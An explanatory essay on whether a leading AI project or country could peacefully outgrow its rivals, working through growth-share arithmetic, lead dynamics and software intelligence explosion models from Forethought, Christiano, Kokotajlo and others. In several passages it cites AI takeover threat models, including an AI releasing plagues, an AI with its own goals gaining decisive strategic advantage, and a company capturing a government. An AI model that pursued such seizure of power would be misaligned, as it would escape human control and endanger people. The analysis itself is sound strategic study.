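# Can a leading AI project peacefully outgrow its rivals?

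## What would it mean for an AI project to outgrow its rivals peacefully?

An AI project is an organisation that develops frontier AI, the most capable systems of its time. It may be a company, a government programme, or a coalition that acts as one. A leading project may earn more, do research faster and attract more investment than its rivals. If those gains widen its lead, its share of the economy could keep rising without it having to attack anyone, perhaps until it produces more than everyone else combined. People who study the future of AI have debated since at least 2014 whether this could happen.

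The usual starting point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One chapter asks whether a single project could end up dictating the future. To do so, it would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other things large enough for "complete world domination". *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, summarised the reasoning. A project gains this advantage if the gap between its capability and everyone else's grows big enough. A fast takeoff, a rapid climb to AI far beyond human level, widens the gap. Regulation, expropriation and the spread of ideas also matter.

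That definition doesn't mention weapons, but readers have mostly pictured them. In the reading group, one commenter's example was Cortés and Pizarro conquering empires with a few hundred men. Another example was the United States in 1945, had it used its first atom bombs on Soviet cities. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala wrote that an AI plausibly needs some offensive capability that overcomes humanity's defences. In his scenario, an AI releases plagues and then rebuilds with drone factories it bought legally. A reader replied that domination could also come gradually and economically, as AIs became better than humans at one job after another.

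Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth, without aggression or breaking international norms. If it could, much thinking about security overlooks this route. Deterrence and alliances are designed for attacks and threats of attack, but a government whose rival's economy grows by 13% a year has no hostile act to respond to, and its own citizens may be getting richer too.

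### Influence, and what counts as peaceful

The leader is the project or country ahead in AI, and the follower is the one behind it. Influence means the share of world output, productive assets or political decisions that an actor controls.

"Controls" matters a lot in that definition. KatjaGrace pointed out that the copies of one AI program could together outproduce the rest of humanity and still give nobody a strategic advantage, because different owners across society would run them for their own purposes. Grace thought this was the usual outcome for a new technology. So a company whose models do half the world's work does not necessarily control half the world's output. If competition keeps its prices low, most of the gains go to its customers.

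Output and assets can also diverge. A commenter in the same group, diegocaleiro, imagined someone who becomes 10,000 times better at building houses but builds one only for himself. He sells nothing, so the local economy looks the same as before. A project that keeps its AI's work in-house could likewise be much stronger than its sales suggest, which is a reason to look at what an actor owns as well as what it sells. For scale, Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital (factories, machines, power plants and so on) at about $400 trillion. Political decisions are harder to count than output or assets, and whether wealth gives its owner a say in them or merely invites expropriation is a separate problem.

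Peaceful growth is growth through research, trade, investment and lawful politics, without force, sabotage or theft. A cyberattack on a competitor's data centre is clearly outside it. Some other acts are less clear:

- **Export controls.** A government that bans the sale of AI chips to a rival country uses no force and breaks none of its own laws. It does mean to slow the rival down.
- **Refusing to sell.** If Washington stopped American companies from selling new technologies abroad, Forethought notes, US output would fall, but the US share of future world output would rise, because other countries would have less to copy.
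- **Aggressive lobbying.** A company can press for regulation that happens to suit it, fight antitrust cases, and try to make the government over-reliant on its services.

All of these fit the wording of the definition, and it seems right to count them as peaceful. But a company that builds a better product raises its own growth, while a government that withholds chips lowers someone else's. Although the two have the same effect on the leader's share, the follower is unlikely to see them as equivalent. A forecast of peaceful dominance that relies on slowing the follower's growth therefore also assumes that the follower will tolerate it.

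### Three different contests

"Outgrowing one's rivals" can mean three things, and evidence about one of them often tells us little about the others.

Companies often outgrow their rivals in the sense of gaining a larger share of an industry. Google has dominated web search for two decades, but its parent company's revenue is still well under 1% of world output.

A country or bloc outgrows the rest of the world if it comes to produce more than all other countries combined, and eventually nearly everything. Forethought estimates that the United States already produces about 25% of world output, and more than half together with its allies.

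A single company can also outgrow the rest of the world, including its own country. This is the strangest of the three cases, and the one in which the project would have to grow by far the most. Discussing the example of the atom bomb, Grace remarked that the United States might have dominated the world in 1945, but it was already a large fraction of the world, and any small group inside the bomb project would have found it hard to do the same.

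### The arithmetic of shares

How long does outgrowing take? Let L be the leader's output and R the output of everyone else in the contest. The leader's share is s = L/(L + R), so the ratio of its share to everyone else's is

s/(1 − s) = L/R.

Suppose the leader grows at a continuous rate g_L and the rest at g_R. (A continuous rate compounds at every instant, so 10% continuous comes to about 10.5% over a year.) The ratio L/R then grows at the difference between the two rates, g_L − g_R. The leader has half of the total when L equals R, which is when the ratio reaches 1. Solving for the time gives

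t = ln((1 − s)/s) / (g_L − g_R).

A country with 25% of world output that grows 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else would match the rest of the world's combined output in about 11 years. The rest of the world starts three times its size, and the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, divided by 0.10 is 11. A project with 1/100,000 of world output and the same growth advantage would need about 115 years, since the logarithm of 99,999 is about 11.5. The project starts 25,000 times smaller than the country but takes only about ten times as long, because the time needed grows with the logarithm of the size ratio. However, it would have to keep its growth advantage for all 115 years, which is a long time.

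| Starting position | 10 points faster | 50 points faster | Output triples each year relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a third of its industry | 7 years | 1.4 years | 0.6 years |
| Country with a quarter of world output | 11 years | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| Project with 1/100,000 of world output | 115 years | 23 years | 10.5 years |

*Time to reach half of the total, if the growth gap stays constant.*

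Only the gap between the growth rates matters. A leader growing at 13% against 3% gains share as fast as one growing at 110% against 100%, so a general boom speeds up the leader's gains only if it widens the gap. No one has to get poorer for the leader to gain share. In the country example, if the rest of the world grows at 3%, it is nearly 40% richer by the time the leader catches up with it.

The country's share can keep growing after it reaches half of world output. At the same 10-point gap, it takes 33 years from the start to reach 90% and 57 years to reach 99%.

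A growth gap of ten percentage points a year is large. By Forethought's figures, Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, which would require a gap of only about two points if spread over a century. The formula's weakest assumption is that the gap holds steady for the whole period. Followers copy the leader, which closes the gap, but it could widen if growth becomes superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself rises over time.

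### Does a project need to be bigger than the world?

The same arithmetic helps explain a guest note by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in KatjaGrace's post for the 2014 reading group. Christiano doubted that a small group could turn a new technology into a decisive strategic advantage. He argued that even if the group has better technology, the rest of the world is so much larger that it will usually still do further research faster. And since a technology is more useful when more people use it, the group will normally sell or lease it to everyone else. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he called conceivable but unlikely.

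The project in the bottom row of the table has about 1/100,000 of world output, which was roughly a billion dollars. To match everyone else combined, it has to multiply its output about 100,000-fold relative to theirs. The logarithm of 100,000 is the 11.5 in the calculation above, so the growth gap multiplied by the time must equal 11.5. A 10-point gap takes 115 years and a 100-point gap takes under twelve. A sudden leap in productivity would do it at once, and this leap is what Christiano doubted. If anything, his figure was too low, since a 10,000-fold gain would bring the project to only about 9% of world output.

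The commenter diegocaleiro objected that even a 10,000-fold threshold was too high. He argued that a project would not need half the world economy if it controlled the right small part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. He added that a project could also steal faster than the world economy grows, and so own most of what others made.

Christiano replied that the numbers were still daunting. A 10,000-fold gain would leave the project with a modest fraction of total output, and a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. The theft scenario works only if the project is better at theft than the rest of the world. AI seemed to him better suited to production than to war, which also takes heavy investment in people and equipment. He thought others were much more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than a productive firm was to start taking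 the world's resources without serious repercussions.

The objection is a good one about decisive strategic advantage in general, because an army is worth far more in a fight than its share of output suggests. It applies less to the peaceful route, which excludes taking over armies and stealing. A peaceful version would need some small part of the economy that everyone else depends on and that a project could acquire through ordinary purchase and investment.

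Christiano described something close to this himself. Suppose the capacity to do AI research suddenly went from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then find itself with 90%, without producing any more than it had the day before. The ratio L/R would rise 90,000-fold, almost the same as the gap between a billion-dollar project and half the world, entirely because prices changed. This could happen only if the change surprised nearly everyone. Otherwise other investors would see what the asset will be worth and bid for it early, and the company would have to share the gain with them. Christiano judged the scenario not too likely, and thought that clearer communication could make it even less likely.

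### The first seventeen doublings

Grace returned to the question of starting size in 2019, in reply to an argument based on the great powers. It held that a leading nation with a thirty-year lead could have taken over the world several times in the past three centuries, so a lead of three years or less might be enough if AI made progress ten to a hundred times faster. Grace answered that the thirty-year figure applies to countries, which are already fairly close to the size of the world. If an AI project is three doublings away from taking over, we mostly need to explain how it made the first seventeen.

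Her count is a little generous, but her point holds. A project with 1/100,000 of world output is about seventeen doublings from parity, so roughly fourteen come before the last three. An argument for how a country with a quarter of world output could pull away from the rest covers only the last few doublings, while a company has to complete all of them.

Companies have since covered some of that distance. Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at a yearly rate (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) puts world output at $120 trillion, so the company's revenue equals about 1/1,800 of it. Parity is eleven doublings away from there, so about six of the seventeen are done. This comparison overstates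 the company's share, because revenue includes money that it passes on to its suppliers, whereas world output counts only the value that each producer adds. Covering the remaining distance would take 75 years with a 10-point growth gap, or about seven years if the company's output tripled every year relative to everyone else's.

Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* makes a similar calculation for the whole frontier AI industry. If the industry's revenue kept tripling every year, it would, "very naively", match the size of today's world economy in about six years. Epoch AI uses the figure to show that within six years either growth will slow or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy. It does not consider the figure a reasonable forecast. Several competing companies would share an industry of that size, so no one project would account for all of it. Nolan reports that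 Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and that the company returned to an operating loss.

Even Anthropic's largest estimate of its own market is less than half of world output. The company was reportedly preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it would have if it captured every possible sale, is worth more than $30 trillion. Fortune notes that this is about a quarter of world output, or roughly the whole US economy. A company that won all $30 trillion would only be where the country in the worked example starts.

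## Does a head start grow or shrink when everyone speeds up?

The arithmetic of shares starts from the assumption that the leader grows faster than its rivals. But being ahead in AI doesn't by itself make a project grow faster than a rival that does the same things six months later. The leader pulls away only if growth speeds up over time, because it then reaches each faster rate of growth before the rival does.

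### The same path, six months later

Suppose the leader's output at time t is Y(t) and grows at the continuous rate g(t). The follower takes the same path T years later, so its output is Y(t − T) and its growth rate is g(t − T), which are the figures the leader had T years ago. T is the clock-time lead, meaning how long the follower needs to reach the point where the leader stands now. The leader's extra growth is

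g(t) − g(t − T) ≈ T × g′(t),

where g′(t) is how fast the growth rate itself is rising. (The approximation is good if growth speeds up fairly evenly over the length of the lead.) Under steady exponential growth g′ is zero, and so is the leader's extra growth, however long its lead. To get a 10-point advantage out of a six-month lead, growth would have to rise by 20 percentage points every year, from 3% to 23% to 43% and so on.

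The size ratio comes from adding up the growth that the leader has already had and the follower hasn't:

Y(t) / Y(t − T) = exp(growth accumulated over the last T years).

When two projects grow at the same rate, a six-month lead makes the leader larger relative to the follower the faster they both grow. At 3% growth a year, the leader is 1.5% bigger. At 100% continuous growth a year, it is 1.65 times as big. If output doubles every month, it is 64 times as big, because the follower is six doublings behind.

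Forethought works through a slower case. A country whose output is 50% bigger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth. If both countries follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, the 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader's output is then 128 times its rival's, or over 99% of their combined output. In general, the leader passes 99% once output doubles between six and seven times in the length of its lead. That requires a doubling time of about two years for a 14-year lead, or about four weeks for a six-month lead.

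The 14-year figure is a bit doubtful, though, because a country can be 50% bigger only because it has 50% more people. In that case it isn't ahead in technology, and unless size itself speeds up growth, there is no reason for it to reach the fast growth 14 years early.

The ratio also falls again when growth slows. Suppose output doubles monthly for a year and then returns to growing 3% a year. When the leader slows, the follower still has six months of doubling left, after which it is again only 1.5% behind. To keep any of its 64-fold advantage, the leader has to use those six months to get something that the follower can't get later in the same way.

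Most contests don't start with two near-equals. If everyone else's growth rate follows the leader's T years later, a speed-up from slow growth multiplies L/R, the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's, by roughly the same exponential. The leader reaches half of total output when that factor makes up for the difference in starting size.

| Starting position | Factor needed | Doubling time needed with a six-month lead | With a one-year lead |
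|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a third of its industry | 2 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Country with a quarter of world output | 3 | 3.8 months | 7.6 months |
| Company with 1/1,800 of world output | 1,800 | 17 days | 34 days |

*How fast output must be doubling for the leader to reach half of the total.*

The company in the bottom row has about the same revenue as Anthropic. With a six-month lead, it would have to double its output every 17 days for six months before anyone else could grow that fast.

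### When size sets the pace

The cause of the acceleration hasn't mattered so far. In Forethought's main model it is size. Once AI can do both mental and physical work, an economy can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output, which buys more labour. The model uses a hyperbolic equation,

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as big grows twice as fast. Take two economies that start at 2 and 1, with k = 0.01 and time in years:

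| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2% | 51 |

Little seems to happen for decades, and then most of the divergence comes in the last few years. The smaller economy reaches an output of 2 in year 50, so it follows the same path as the larger one, always 50 years behind. The relation between lead and size ratio still holds. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, which is impossible, so some limit has to slow it down first. From then on, the smaller economy can catch up.

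If size sets the growth rate, the biggest economy pulls away, and that may not be the one with the best AI. Economies can also become bigger by joining together. Forethought points out that if the United States has a quarter of world output and the rest of the world trades as one bloc, the bloc outgrows the United States. A small country with a six-month lead in AI gains no advantage under this equation unless the lead first makes its economy large.

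Both versions assume that growth accelerates, and Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. If they are right, a lead in AI will be worth about as much in ten years as it is today.

### Thirty years in the industrial era, four months with AI

Much of the debate about leads grew out of a disagreement over how suddenly AI would transform the economy. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that the change would be gradual, because before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already changes the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one where world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. This is slow only by comparison, since growth would go from about 17% a year to 69%. That increase would do little for a project with a six-month lead, whose size relative to its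 rival would go from 1.09 times to 1.41 times.

In a discussion of the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this picture. He thought growth would stay at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. In his view, a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have far less than 10% of the effect, as chimpanzees do compared with humans. If capability jumps like that, the length of the lead hardly matters, because even a project that is only a week ahead has the entire jump to itself for that week.

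Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could end up able to take over the world even if change is gradual. He accepted Christiano's description of the future as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Others who expected gradual change had often concluded that no single project could dominate, because rivals would always be close behind.

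Grace answered this great-power argument by counting doublings. Kokotajlo took its thirty-year figure from military history. By 1860, one iron-hulled steamship could defeat all the best fleets of 1850 together. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a thirty-year lead becomes a lead of 3 to 0.3 years.

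The thirty-year figure is rough. An army sent back to 1910 would soon need fuel and spare parts that nobody there could supply, and a real country thirty years ahead would have spent those years trading with its neighbours. Still, the figure isn't absurd, and it is harder to explain how anyone gets that far ahead when the rest of the world does most of the research.

Kokotajlo used a toy model to explore this question. Each project discovers ideas at its own rate and decides whether to publish or hoard them. It can use its own hoarded ideas plus all the public ones. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with, even though all the others combined discover more. If it adds to its hoard slightly faster than the second-best project, the gap between them widens, because both have the same public ideas. If having more ideas speeds up research, the gap widens faster.

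Ideas also spread through leaks, spies and sales, but he thought these would speed up much less than research, since people and institutions would still move at a human pace. He also addressed the objection that the others could form a coalition, replying that sharing AI research is harder than joining an embargo and that a successful coalition would just be another project.

In his scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early on, funded by investors or governments. One of them is a year ahead, but its lead later narrows to six months. He wrote that six months would by then be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but the speeds he had assumed give 5 to 50 years. The company's lead therefore meets his thirty-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times faster than in the industrial era.

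Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a takeoff of this kind would leave a single project, or a single AI, able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He worried about an AI with its own goals inside the leading project, and didn't expect a human group to use the advantage.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In January 2021 Kokotajlo published *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He wrote that a key part of his argument was wrong and that, as far as he could tell, none of his critics had caught the mistake. He had measured the lead in hoarded ideas when arguing that it would grow, but in years when arguing that it would be enough. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to be a year ahead.

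He explained it with two identical cars that accelerate one after the other on the ramp to a highway. The distance between them increases, but if the first car entered the ramp three seconds ahead, it is still three seconds ahead on the highway. If they accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the first car is 13.5 metres ahead when the second sets off. Once both are doing 30 metres per second, it is 90 metres ahead. The distance corresponds to the capability lead, which is how much better the leader's technology is at a given moment. The three seconds correspond to the clock-time lead. The analogy describes what happens if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself.

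A growing gap doesn't necessarily mean a growing share either. In the review's version of the model, progress is proportional to the number of ideas a project can use, which makes growth exponential. If one project has 200 ideas and another has 100, they will at some point have 2,000 and 1,000. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 1,000, but the ratio is still two to one.

When projects grow exponentially at the same rate, the absolute gap between the leader and the others widens ever faster, but the ratio between them and the time followers need to reach the leader's current level stay the same. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a view on which AI that automates AI research makes progress compound exponentially, so the gap could only grow until even a small lead became insurmountable. That conclusion needs a stronger assumption, such as faster-than-exponential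 growth or an advantage that followers can't reproduce.

In reality, projects also learn from public research. Kokotajlo imagined a leader that makes only 10% of its discoveries in-house and gets the other 90% from ideas available to everyone. This is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally and providing 90% of the first car's acceleration. The first car gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in time shrinks greatly.

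When everyone speeds up, a leader's head start can grow in ideas but shrink in time, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the leader gains 100 ideas a year, of which 90 are public and 10 are its own, and its rival gains only the 90 public ones. The leader starts 270 ideas ahead, which is three years of the rival's progress. If everything then speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 900 ideas a year and could gain 270 in less than four months. After three years at the faster pace, the leader has added 300 more ideas of its own. Its lead has more than doubled to 570 ideas, but the rival could gain that many in under eight months.

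By the 2019 argument, the leader needs to be three years ahead at the new speed. That is a lead of 2,700 ideas, the same as thirty years at the old speed, so the speed-up doesn't reduce the number of ideas the leader needs. A project that is three years ahead before the speed-up has a tenth of that lead. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader does only a small part of the research, keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the 20th century.

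### How much of the research would be enough?

Kokotajlo withdrew only the claim that a project could easily keep a lead of 0.3 to 3 years. He still thought that a lead of this length would probably be decisive during a takeoff, and that such leads are fairly common in technology. He also thought a corporation would probably be able to keep its lead if about 30% of the strategically relevant research happened inside it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

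He gave no calculation for the 30%, but the same invented numbers allow a rough check. A leader that makes 10 of its 100 yearly discoveries in-house needs about 24 years at the tenfold speed to get 2,700 ideas ahead. If it makes 30 of them in-house, and again starts three years ahead, it reaches the equivalent lead in a little over six years. With progress 100 times faster, the first wait shrinks to about two and a half years and the second to about eight months. So the claim looks reasonable if the takeoff is fast and lasts a few years.

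However, these figures assume the rival discovers nothing itself. If it makes and keeps 20 discoveries for every 30 of the leader's, the wait at the tenfold speed goes back to 24 years. The wait depends on how much more the leader discovers than its closest rival, and a company that does 30% of the world's research can have a competitor that does nearly as much.

The thirty-year bar may also be too low for this purpose. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether any one step up in capability would be decisive. Very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over someone with only today's systems, but not necessarily over a rival whose AI is slightly worse. A short lead in time amounts to many steps only if progress is fast and the steps don't keep getting harder.

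The review also narrowed the disagreement about who could do this. Christiano had said that a major world power could well pull ahead in technology and win a war, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that smaller entities such as companies could do the same. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company taking over the US government, through lobbying and activism aided by its technology and perhaps some "skullduggery", rather than going to war with it. That would let a company skip most of the seventeen doublings, but through politics rather than growth, and the skullduggery at least would not be peaceful.

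### Will the lead keep its length?

In August 2025 Kokotajlo returned to his old argument in the comments under Forethought's essay. If progress runs 100 times faster than normal, he wrote, a six-month lead should be like a 50-year lead in military technology. A country as small as Israel could then outgrow the rest of the world, provided that nobody attacked or blockaded it. This works only if the lead is still six months after the speed-up. He thought it would be, because ideas spread as fast as people can take products apart and learn how to make them.

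The essay's author asked why AI should speed up inventing by a factor of 100 but copying by less. The author and Kokotajlo were picturing different followers. Kokotajlo had in mind countries without comparable AI, and he agreed that copying might also become almost 100 times faster if Germany, France and Brazil all had their own superintelligent workforces.

In a simple model, the leader advances at a constant pace u, and the follower closes a fraction δ of the capability gap each year by copying. The gap grows while it is small, because there is little to copy, and stops growing when it reaches u/δ. The follower is then 1/δ years behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading and a following country under agreements to restrain AI, has a similar stationary gap, though its follower also does its own research.

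If δ is 0.5, the follower ends up two years behind, whatever the leader's pace. In Kokotajlo's case, research becomes 100 times faster and copying does not. The follower is still two years behind, but the capability gap is 100 times as large. If copying also becomes 100 times faster, the capability gap is the same as it was before the speedup, and the follower is only about a week behind.

By the end of the exchange, the essay's author had partly come round to Kokotajlo's view. In a very fast software intelligence explosion, where AI keeps improving AI software without needing more hardware, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers who also think four times as fast. German firms using six-month-old AI could plausibly be too slow to copy the leader's products. But once software progress levelled off, the followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's,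 and they could still catch up if building the factories and robots would take years more. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial phases to overlap, so that by the time the follower's AI was nearly as good, the leader would have more than half of the productive capacity that mattered for further growth.

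## Does leading in AI speed up the leader's own research?

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next model. If the leader's models are better at this work than anyone else's, its research should go faster. Its next model should then arrive sooner and be even better at research. The lead could widen this way without the project selling anything or building factories.

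However, researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work. Progress keeps speeding up only if the amount of research that AI can do grows faster than the amount needed for the next improvement.

### The doubling test

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, compares the two forces in a toy model. It assumes that AI already does all of the research, that the project has a fixed stock of chips, and that only the software improves. Software here means everything except the hardware: the AI model's design, the training methods, the data and the tools around the model.

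At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which produces one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need 4.5 months. Progress keeps slowing because each doubling takes longer than the last.

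Now suppose the second doubling requires only three papers. It then takes 1.5 months, and the third takes just over a month. The intervals shrink so quickly that, in theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

Each doubling of the software doubles the workforce, so progress accelerates if the next doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last. Eth and Davidson capture this in a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each software doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and twice as many researchers share the work:

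time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2.

The doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. Forethought works through an example of each, both starting from a doubling time of one month.

| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 30 days | 41 days | 55 days | 74 days | 100 days |
| r = 3 | 30 days | 19 days | 12 days | 7.6 days | 4.8 days |

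With r at 3, the intervals add up to 81 days, at which point the formula gives infinite progress. With r at 0.7, software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months. Forethought judged this perhaps similar to a year's progress in the best AI systems at the time, from software and hardware together. So the first project to automate its research could make large gains within a year even if its progress then fizzles.

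### Is r above 1?

We can estimate r before full automation because human researchers face the same diminishing returns. The method is to divide the rate at which software has improved by the rate at which research effort has grown. For example, algorithms in general have become about 28% more efficient per year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates has grown by about 7% per year. This gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson warn against putting much trust in it. Epoch AI made more careful estimates for particular fields, usually measuring effort by the number of researchers.

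| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, in data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson rely most on image recognition, the closest of these to today's AI. A preliminary analysis by Epoch AI suggested that r for language models is at least as high. Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate upwards, because the figures measure how efficiently researchers can train a model to a fixed standard and so leave out much of the gain from new abilities and from improvements made after the main training run. Each omission might double r, so their best guess becomes 1 to 4. They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' computing power grew over the years the data cover, while the scenario holds it constant.

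The threshold lies inside that range, and the adjustments are large enough to move the estimate across it. The data can't support a conclusion much stronger than Eth and Davidson's, which is that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely".

Training time could also slow the loop, because a large model can take months to train and each generation of AI researchers might have to wait for the next. But better software also reduces the compute needed for training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a project can finish its training runs in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. Forethought therefore expects retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

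### How far could it go?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, turns this reasoning into a forecast. It assumes that AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power stays fixed. A simulation then draws three uncertain numbers at random, over and over:

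- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research.** r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **The room for improvement.** Software can become a million to ten million billion times as efficient (6 to 16 orders of magnitude) before it reaches its limits.

In about 60% of the runs, more than three years of AI progress fit into one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years do. For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2, which wrote mostly incoherent text, to ChatGPT.

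These are years of overall progress, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software and half to computing power. In their scenario all the progress has to come from software, so fitting three years into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The median initial speed-up is already eightfold. The 60% forecast therefore depends mostly on progress not slowing down too soon, whereas ten years in one requires progress to accelerate and its limits to be far away.

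The acceleration ends because r can't stay high. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit, where more research no longer helps. If r starts at the median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the limit. If the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, the acceleration lasts five or six doublings, a gain of about 45-fold. After that, each doubling takes longer than the last, though progress can remain much faster than today's for a while.

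Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their estimate of the distance to the limit is largely guesswork. They also assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. On the other hand, a real project would probably keep adding chips.

### Can more researchers make up for missing chips?

The main objection is that AI research is experimental. Researchers have to train models to find out whether a new training method works. A million AI researchers sharing the chips of a thousand human researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Perhaps software improved so quickly in the past largely because researchers had more computing power every year.

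Forethought replies that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and that small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Forethought also says that careful AI researchers could remove bugs before a run, stop unpromising runs early and choose better experiments to begin with, and that some work, such as writing better prompts or building tools around a model, doesn't need many chips. But it accepts that having to work around a shortage of chips could itself reduce r.

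How much it would help depends on how well labour can substitute for computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written after Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview, uses the formula

speed of software research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where labour measures how many times faster the researchers work. If they work 20 times as fast with the same chips, research goes about five times as fast. The exponents are a guess. Redwood Research also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and those values give speed-ups of 2.5 and 8.

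Some interviews point towards the higher value. AI researchers told the forecasting project AI 2027 that they would make progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. In the same formula, this implies an exponent of about 0.2 for compute and so about 0.8 for labour. However, researchers can more easily imagine working with fewer chips than predict what a laboratory would do with thousands of extra colleagues and no extra chips.

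The formula's assumption that enough labour can always make up for missing compute matters even more than its exponents. Each doubling of labour adds less than 50% to the speed, but the speed has no maximum. Economists call this an elasticity of substitution of one. With an elasticity below one, the amount of compute would set a maximum speed, however many researchers were added. Davidson and Houlden's simulation also assumes an elasticity of one, so their 60% is too high if labour and compute are poor substitutes. Redwood Research trusts its own formula only for labour increases of less than about thirtyfold, and full automation as Davidson and Houlden define it means a 900-fold increase.

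### From lines of code to speed of progress

The feedback loop has partly begun, since AI already does some of the research at every leading company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. As of May, Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of that code.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Lines of code measure quantity, and engineers also do other work. If an engineer used to spend half their time writing code and now writes it eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, similarly argued that the gain in research output is probably much smaller than the gain in code, though some colleagues disagreed. Human code review has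 already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

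Even if researchers did work four times as fast, overall AI progress would speed up by less. By Redwood Research's formula, software research would go about 2.15 times as fast if they had the same chips. Software accounts for perhaps two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress would go about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood Research guessed that staff were working only about 1.55 times as fast, which would make overall progress less than 1.2 times as fast.

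Anthropic has since begun to measure how much of its research and development work AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of three figures that AI developers should publish. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate how far AI had automated them. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

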